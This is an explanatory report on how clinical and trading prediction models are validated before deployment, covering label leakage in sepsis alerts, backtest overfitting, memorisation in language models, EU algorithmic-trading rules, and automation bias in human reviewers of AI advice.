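A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test and often antibiotics. Those orders enter the record within minutes, usually before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A model trained on such records learns that an antibiotic order strongly predicts sepsis. Its score then rises because the doctor has already acted, so the alert gives the doctor no new information. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input.

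Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They scored the same model three times and stopped counting its predictions at an earlier point each time:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
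| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The last row comes closest to measuring what a hospital wants from an early warning. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the usual scoring gave the model credit for patients a doctor had already spotted. An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. It may have fallen below 0.5 because the researchers used each patient's highest score, and patients with sepsis often had little time to reach a high one before treatment began.

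Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Less data is available early in a hospital stay, and the AUROC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if it had relied on those orders. Becker's Hospital Review reported the AUROC of 0.62 as 62% accuracy, a common misreading. At that stage, the model had caught only 38% of the sepsis cases.

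Timing mattered as much in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a study of 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital visit, 31% of alerts concerned patients who had it, but the figure was 7.6% when counting only sepsis within six hours of the alert. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

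A hospital can run Kamran's test on any model whose past scores it has kept. It needs the times of each score and each patient's first relevant order, and discards every score after that order. The order is only a proxy for suspicion, because some doctors order a lactate test as a routine precaution. Even so, a large drop in accuracy is a good reason to ask the vendor which inputs record what clinicians did and which record the patient's condition.

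### The second version in four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which addressed earlier criticisms and can be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems after each switched to the new version. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold at the score where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

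| Health system | AUROC per encounter | Score that caught 60% | PPV per encounter | Alerts per case of sepsis within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 |

The new version beat the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at every site. It also did much better on the test of early warning. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

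The third column gives the strongest reason to test a model locally. A threshold of 35 would have suited MetroHealth, but Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of cases, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more patients than it expected. AUROC was also a poor guide to the number of false alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

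The model may perform worse elsewhere than it did in the study. All four systems had tuned it first, so the results do not apply to a hospital that installs it untuned. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that is slow to process blood counts would have no usable score for such patients.

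The alerts were also live during the study, which could have affected the count of sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient might count as a correct prediction partly because of the alert. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. But the old version had also been sending alerts, so both periods could contain the same distortion.

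### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. With the same software and patients, the AUROC was 0.86 when calculated by patient, 0.62 when calculated by prediction, and 0.53 when calculated by prediction with repeat alerts muted for eight hours.

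The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a long stay can generate hundreds. Evaluators can judge the model by patient, reducing these scores to one number, typically the highest, and checking whether the patient developed sepsis. They can also judge it by prediction, checking whether sepsis followed each score within a set time. Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for 20 readings on the first morning, and sepsis begins the next evening. Evaluators would count this as one success over the whole stay, but as 20 false alarms if they judged each prediction with a four-hour limit.

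Tuttle and colleagues also identify a bias in how they and others score by patient. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score in the whole stay. This method ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay of a patient who later developed sepsis. It also depends on when sepsis began, which no clinician knows in advance. Patients without sepsis also had few chances to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis.

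Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, but their AUROC for a four-hour limit was 0.75 to 0.86, well above 0.62. Part of the gap probably comes from tuning, since the Boston hospitals used the untuned version. Another part may come from how the AUROC was calculated. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. If all the hours go into one calculation, ranking new arrivals, who develop sepsis more often, above patients who have been stable for days also raises the AUROC. Their study is a preprint, and its hourly figures late in the stay rest on few cases, because 72% of the sepsis began within 12 hours.

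The right way to evaluate the model depends on what staff will do with its score. If a high score puts a patient on a list for closer observation during the whole stay, evaluating by patient is reasonable. If it pages a nurse who has to act at once, the hospital should evaluate by prediction. In Boston, there were 24 false alerts for each correct one when counted by prediction, compared with 6 when counted by patient.

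The two studies also seem to disagree about muting. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that an early false alarm often silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Their calculation leaves out any benefit from a nurse watching the patient after the first alert, so it may overstate the harm. It still shows that a setting outside the model can undo most of the model's value. A hospital should therefore test the alerts as staff will receive them, with the threshold and muting rule in place.

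The average can also hide a weaker result for the group with the most cases. In Boston, the AUROC by patient was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for people over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases.

### What silent running adds

The Boston hospitals were running the model silently when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the alerts could not influence who received antibiotics or who met the definition of sepsis. Silent testing therefore removes the distortion in the study of the four health systems. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the old version's alerts. After the switch, they kept the old version running silently. A hospital can do this with little extra work when it replaces one model with another.

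Silent running also tests the data feed. A past record includes corrections that laboratories made later, and it may list a lactate value under the time when the nurse drew the blood, even if the value arrived 50 minutes later. A model tested on that record receives the value 50 minutes earlier than it would on the ward. With live data, the team can compare what the model received with what the record eventually contained, and may find a renamed test or a missing unit before any patient is affected.

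How long to run silently depends on how many cases the hospital sees. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points either way, it needs:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369 cases of sepsis

The Boston hospitals, which had 1,049 cases in 11 weeks, would reach that number in about four weeks. A hospital with 2,000 stays a month and the same 3.3% sepsis rate would need almost six months. A smaller hospital may have to accept a less precise estimate or pool its results with similar hospitals.

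While the test runs, nobody acts on the model's correct warnings. A committee can limit this delay by fixing the number of cases and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise the test may run too long, or end as soon as the results look good.

### Limited release and the case of TREWS

Testing a model on past records, or running it with its scores hidden from clinicians, cannot show whether clinicians will act on an alert or whether patients will benefit. That requires showing alerts to some clinicians while a comparable group does not see them. After the study by Kamran and colleagues, Epic told Becker's that organisations using the same model in other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

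The best support for Epic's reply is a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) at MetroHealth, which used the first version. Among the 598 emergency patients with sepsis, one group had software that alerted both their clinicians and a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours with standard care, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026). They also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 with standard care. The trial took place at one hospital, and the pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the gain. Still, it shows that a model that ranks patients poorly can be useful if its alerts reach someone who can act on them.

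TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, has the best-known claim to have saved lives. It looks for patterns in a patient's readings over time, accounts for other illnesses that can resemble sepsis, and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. At one hospital, its designers delayed alerts until a sign of organ trouble appeared, as clinicians had requested. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports a sensitivity of 82% across five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. That 38% is not directly comparable with the PPVs of Epic's model, because the clinicians had seen the alerts before judging whether patients had sepsis.

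*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of TREWS on deaths. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the main analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

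TREWS monitored all of these patients, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and cannot show how many patients would have died without the system. Response times were also not random. Clinicians may have been slower on understaffed wards or with patients whose symptoms were unusual, and these patients might have died more often anyway. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians hurried to the patients who looked worst. Statistical adjustment can only correct for recorded differences. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also stand to earn money from licensing the system.

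Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, attributes much of TREWS's better record than Epic's model to clinicians' involvement in its design. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ, as he acknowledges, in training data, definitions and institutional support, and nobody has randomised hospitals between them.

A hospital group can learn more from releasing a system if its hospitals adopt it at different times. Taj and colleagues describe a study by Escobar and colleagues (2020) in which 19 hospitals did this with a system that warned when patients were deteriorating. Remote nurses reviewed the system's scores. Among patients who reached the alert level, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals that had the system than at those still waiting for it. Randomising the order of adoption would have strengthened the comparison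 at little extra cost. Taj and colleagues found only nine studies of AI in live use in general adult medicine that met their criteria. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised.

### Backtests that find profit in noise

Trading firms begin with a backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. A backtest is quick and inexpensive, but it does not show how the strategy's own orders would have moved prices. It may also assume that every order was filled at the quoted price, or use a database that omits companies that later failed.

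A less obvious problem comes from trying many versions of a strategy and keeping the best. Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of that return. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of 0, but in a backtest of y years, luck alone will typically move its measured annual ratio by about 1 ÷ √y. If a firm tests N such strategies and picks the winner, it can expect:

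best Sharpe ratio ≈ m(N) ÷ √y

Here m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best ratio, 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Many investors would consider a ratio above 1 good. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), which derived this result, warns that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than about 45 independent versions. A computer can try that many in a few minutes. The formula assumes independent versions, but small variations on one idea are not independent, so the effective number of trials is hard to count.

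Data from Quantopian, a website where amateurs and professionals wrote trading algorithms, suggest that the problem is common in practice. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their results over at least the next six months. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratio. The gap between backtested and later performance tended to be larger when an algorithm's author had run more backtests. Professional firms may be more careful, but they rarely publish their failures.

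The usual remedy is to hold back the latest data and test the strategy on them once. If the strategy fails and the team adjusts it and tests again, the team is now using the reserved data to choose the strategy. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the team tried, including those it abandoned. Hospitals face a smaller version of the same problem when they choose an alert threshold and report its accuracy on the same patients. They can avoid this by fixing the threshold before testing it on later patients.

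### Language models that already know what happened

Backtesting a strategy that uses a language model has a further weakness, because the model's training data may cover the test period. If a model trained on text up to 2024 has to predict whether a company's shares will rise after a news story from 2021, it may reproduce the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. As with the antibiotic orders, the model has information in the test that nobody has when making the real decision.

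*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports that language models could often recall exact economic figures and stock index levels from before the end of their training data. Telling a model to ignore anything after a given date did not solve the problem, because its "forecasts" were still about as accurate as its recall. Removing company names did not reliably help either, since the models could often identify the company from a few remaining details. A good result on data from before the training cutoff therefore can't show whether a model is forecasting or remembering.

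How much this inflates profits depends on the task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text available up to a given date. These models predicted next-day share prices from news about as well as a much larger ordinary model, and the researchers concluded that the bias was modest in that case. Perhaps memory helps a model less when it predicts one day's movement from a headline than when it predicts a well-known index level.

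The safest test uses only data from after the model's training cutoff, but for a new model that may be six months or less. Over six months, luck typically moves the annualized Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy by about 1.4, so even a good result proves little. Each time a firm adopts a newer model, it has to start collecting post-cutoff data again. The firm can do this by running the strategy on live prices without placing real trades, which traders call paper trading, but it has to wait long enough to collect a useful amount.

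### What EU rules require before an algorithm trades

In the EU, a MiFID II standard known as RTS 6 requires firms to test a trading algorithm before first using it and again before any substantial update. The firm must show that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must test in an environment separate from live trading. A conformance test then checks whether the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange's systems. Finally, a person designated by senior management must authorise the release.

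RTS 6 also requires limited release. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of securities it trades, the number of exchanges it trades on, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Exchanges must provide testing facilities and require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms.

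These rules protect the market, not the firm's profits, so an algorithm that steadily loses money can pass them all if it trades in an orderly way. A backtest shows a profit or loss but not how the algorithm handles an unexpected message from an exchange, so a firm needs both kinds of test. Testing in a separate environment would not have caught Knight Capital's fault, because the new code worked and the mistake was in its installation on one live server. Limits on the number of orders and the size of positions during the first days of live trading would have been more likely to catch it.

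National regulators have interpreted the rules in different ways. In February 2026, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing to make their supervision more consistent, including on testing and the use of AI in trading. The briefing is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. Linklaters' *MiFID II* notes that ESMA encourages firms to check their own compliance against it.

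### What a pass allows

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation or backtest | The model would have worked on past local data, if those data contain no leaks and the team tried few versions | Whether live data look the same, and whether anyone will act on the output |
| Conformance and stress tests | The software handles messages and heavy traffic as intended | Whether its decisions are any good |
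| Silent running or paper trading | The model works on live data at the chosen threshold | How clinicians will respond, or how the market will react to real orders |
| Limited release with a comparison group | Acting on the output improves results in that setting | Rare disasters, larger scale, and other sites |

Passing one stage of testing justifies only moving to the next. A model that does well on retrospective data is ready to run silently, but not yet to page nurses. Scale is a particular problem in trading because a strategy that earns money with $1 million may move prices against itself with $100 million. A firm should raise its limits in stages and compare its trading costs at each one.

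If a hospital retunes the model or changes the threshold or muting rule, the alert is different, and the hospital needs to repeat at least the retrospective and silent tests. Conditions can also change while the software stays the same, as when the first version of Epic's model began sending many more alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic.

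## Placing human review where it can work

A model that has passed all its tests will still get some cases wrong, and most hospitals and trading firms count on a person to catch those errors. Whether the person succeeds depends on where in the pipeline they work, what they can see and how long they have.

### Approval, supervision and preset limits

Under approval, which engineers call "human in the loop", the system does not act until a person agrees. For example, a doctor signs an order set or a risk officer releases a blocked order. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in, as when a trader can pause an execution algorithm. Under preset limits, a person decides in advance what the system may do, and it acts freely within those limits.

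Preset limits are standard in trading but rare in medicine. One medical example is software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Sánchez reports that it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people.

Requiring a person's approval can prevent harm, but it slows every case. Supervising the system as it runs is faster, but the harm has usually begun before anyone reacts, as it had when Knight's staff saw positions pile up. Preset limits work at any speed, but only against problems that somebody foresaw. Many systems therefore combine them. For example, a pension fund's trader approves a large order once, supervises the algorithm that splits it into smaller orders, and relies on preset limits for each of those.

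### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check the output. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues warned that clinicians' usual time pressure would probably compound errors from automation bias. The editorial accompanied the experiment with deliberately biased chest X-ray software, in which clinicians did not have to manage a ward at the same time.

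The reviewer also needs information that did not come through the same pipeline, because extra time is of little use without it. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient or send a second blood sample. A risk officer can compare the firm's position records with the exchange's.

Regular use of a system may erode a reviewer's competence, meaning their ability to reach the answer without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics introduced software that highlights polyps. In colonoscopies done without the software, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop, and no other study in the review measured skill in this way.

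Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. A junior risk analyst who must telephone the head of a profitable trading desk before blocking its order has less authority in practice than the rules grant. Clinicians also face legal risk whichever way they decide. Sánchez cites an opinion article in which Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service (NHS) has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a better reason than that the system recommended it.

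### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people some wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine the patient's follow-up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

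| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well, so a test with only correct advice would not have shown the value of experience. Even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got fewer than half of the cases right where the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated how suspicious a mammogram looked. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), readers spent less time on each image as the experiment went on.

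The size of the drop is weak evidence about routine screening. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a screening programme would accept, and no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez therefore treats the study as evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The high error rate may even have helped the readers, since people who see a wrong suggestion only once a month have longer to learn to trust the system.

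A smaller 2026 experiment did include unaided readings. Sánchez reports that ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. They had taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. A hospital whose staff review only what the software flags would not catch this kind of error.

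People defer to other people too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A second doctor who reads the first doctor's conclusion before looking at the scan may therefore be a weaker check than planned.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultations, cites a study from ordinary care in which a computer had wrongly labelled electrocardiograms as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. Clinicians rejected most of the errors, perhaps because they could see the tracing and take the patient's pulse.

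### Training doctors to distrust a language model

Training is the usual answer to automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unchanged, and the other half saw recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

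The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average reasoning scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

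Those averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the group given flawed advice did just as well as the other group on those, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a nurse has for an alert, so lack of time is unlikely to explain the result. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the training was useless.

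A second trial tested a warning at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour showed the average accuracy rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. The physicians with these extra cues scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

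The traffic light works like an automated gate, since it gives the physician a second opinion on the advice. It will fail when all the models share a mistake, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could make things worse. The trial gave both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. In a hospital where one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the light would stay green most of the time, and clinicians might stop looking at it.

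### Consultations with a patient in the room

Doctors who can question the patient have a source of information that radiologists reading a single image lack. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested 13 family doctors in Madrid on 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others.

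The researchers also ran the assistant in consultations where the doctor could not see it, which let them count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis by themselves. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first choice matched its diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where it was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the result suggests overreliance but does not establish it.

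Without the arm in which the advice was hidden, a hospital would see doctors following wrong advice 57% of the time and blame the software for all of those errors. Most of them would probably have happened anyway, because the case misled the doctor and the model in the same way. This also limits the benefit of having doctors review the model's advice, since they catch only the errors they would not have made themselves.

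Assistance seemed to help most in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, the assisted doctors did nearly 8 points worse, although the researchers regard this breakdown as exploratory. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up, so the overall gain may be smaller in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the product. The doctors rated their satisfaction with the assistant 4.5 out of 5, but that rating doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes.

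Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two-thirds of them talked to a chatbot that took a history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own, at 3.1 minutes against 4.4.

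Tao and colleagues checked for copying by training a program to distinguish the notes of specialists who had seen a report from those of specialists who had not. The program did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences between the two groups' notes in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. But copying was difficult in this trial, because the specialists read each report on the patient's phone for about 15 seconds and would have had to retype it.

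The reports and the specialists' notes agreed on the diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases compared and openly disagreed in fewer than 6%. Most of the remaining notes were blank. High agreement does not prove independent judgement, because it could occur if the chatbot was usually right or if specialists usually followed it. Only wrong reports could distinguish these explanations. The researchers did not plant any, and planting them would have been hard to justify with real patients. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature, so the suggestions probably had some influence.

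| Study | What the reviewer could check | How often the advice was wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | The mammogram | 12 of 40, planted | Correct readings fell by 37 to 60 points |
| Qazi and colleagues | A written case and reference sources | 3 of 6, planted, for one group | Reasoning scores fell by 14 points over all six cases |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | A simulated patient's answers | About 38%, the assistant's own errors | Wrong diagnosis matched in 57% of cases when visible, 40% when hidden |
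| Tao and colleagues | A real patient | Not measured | No detectable change in notes |

Results seem to improve as reviewers have more independent evidence, but the studies also differ in how often the advice was wrong and in what they measured. Sánchez suggests that people benefit from AI when they can check its output easily. An endoscopist can inspect a highlighted spot in a second, and in one randomised trial such highlighting raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a full diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This difference in effort would explain the pattern, though no trial has tested it directly.

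### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

Reviewers can also reject advice that was right. Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share r of its wrong outputs but spoils a share s of its right ones. After review, the accuracy is:

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

Review improves on the model alone only if a is below r ÷ (r + s).

In the mammography study, the very experienced radiologists were right in 45.5% of cases when the advice was wrong (r = 0.455) and wrong in 17.7% of cases when it was right (s = 0.177). At those rates, their review would raise accuracy only if the model was right less than 72% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the limit is 49%. If the model were right 95% of the time, review by the very experienced group would lower accuracy to about 80%.

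The formula counts every error equally, though errors are seldom equally serious. A reviewer who spoils ten harmless outputs may still be worth having if they stop one fatal dose. The radiologists were also rating images from scratch, which differs somewhat from reviewing a finished decision. Still, a committee should measure s as well as r before assuming a human check can only help.

Other evidence suggests that s can be large. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through six complex cases. All of them could use ordinary reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies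 on the subject find "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. It also reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

A hospital can reduce this damage by limiting what a reviewer may do alone. For instance, a pharmacist could stop a dose on their own judgement but need a second opinion or a new test result to substitute a different one. If the reviewer only delays the action, there is still time to correct a mistaken veto.

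### How many hours review takes

Before assigning review to anyone, a hospital should calculate the workload. At the University of Michigan, the first version of Epic's sepsis model flagged about 18% of hospital stays. For 1,000 patients and five minutes per review:

1,000 × 0.18 × 5 minutes = 900 minutes = 15 hours

At that model's PPV of 12%, about 22 of the 180 alerts would be correct, so staff would spend about 40 minutes reviewing alerts for each correct one. The estimate counts only one alert per patient, so repeat alerts would add to the review time.

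If the 1,000 patients arrive over one day, the 15 hours of review would nearly fill two eight-hour shifts. With one reviewer on duty at a time across two consecutive shifts, each would be busy 94% of the time, and a queue would form because alerts arrive irregularly. Under the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and a fixed five-minute review, the average alert would wait about 38 minutes. With two reviewers on duty at once, the average wait would fall below two minutes, although each would be idle about half the time. That idle time allows review to happen before the patient deteriorates, though a manager looking for savings may see it as waste.

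If the hospital adds the task to a nurse's existing work instead, the nurse will probably spend less time on each alert. With five hours for the same 180 alerts, the nurse has 100 seconds for each, which may be enough to reread the score but not to visit the bedside. Raising the threshold until the model flags 5% of patients would cut the work to just over four hours, but the model would miss more cases. A committee should make this tradeoff openly, because otherwise an overloaded nurse will make it for each alert.

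In fast trading, people cannot approve each order individually, no matter how many reviewers a firm employs. Knight's router produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and one person checking a trade every second without a break would have needed 46 days to review them.

Regulators have begun to acknowledge this limit for AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade, shop and make payments, and said that existing regulatory frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents. She suggested that more sophisticated governance might be necessary, but did not say what it would involve.

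Approval can still cover actions that are rare, large or hard to reverse. A firm might let an agent rebalance a small portfolio within preset limits, but require a trader's approval before it trades a new type of security or raises its own limits. A hospital might let software move a scan up the radiologist's list without approval, since a doctor will read every scan, but require a signature before a patient receives a drug. The rule for which actions need approval must cover totals as well as single steps. Otherwise an agent could stay below a $10,000 approval threshold by making a thousand payments of $9,000.

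### Judging before seeing the output

Asking reviewers for their judgement before showing them the model's keeps their first judgement independent. A radiologist, for example, records a category, then sees the model's suggestion and may change the answer. This could also protect against missed cases, because the radiologist searches the whole image before learning that the software marked nothing. Sánchez recommends the practice in medical training but notes that nobody has evaluated its effect on diagnostic performance.

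A department can check whether the software's suggestions help by comparing the answers a radiologist records before and after seeing them. If the radiologist changes 30 answers in a month and later biopsies show that 25 of the changes were improvements, the suggestions are helping. If many changes went from right to wrong, the department has found automation bias in its staff without running an experiment.

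This method takes more time. Reviewing only the flagged patients took 15 hours in the example above, but judging all 1,000 first would take about 83. The method therefore suits work in which a person examines every case anyway, such as reading scans or seeing patients in a clinic. In trading, a risk officer could write down the largest loss they would expect from a new strategy before seeing the model's estimate, but the method is not useful for child orders.

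People under pressure will also find ways around it. A radiologist who knows the suggestion comes next may enter a quick guess just to reveal it. A department can look for this by checking how long radiologists spend on the first answer and whether its accuracy declines over time.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

The rate at which reviewers override the system is an ambiguous measure of their performance. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero could reflect blind acceptance, an accurate model or a run of easy cases, while a high rate could reflect alert fatigue. Managers can avoid this problem by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them, since they know the right answer in those cases. Airport security has long used this method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then notifies the screener that the weapon was a test image.

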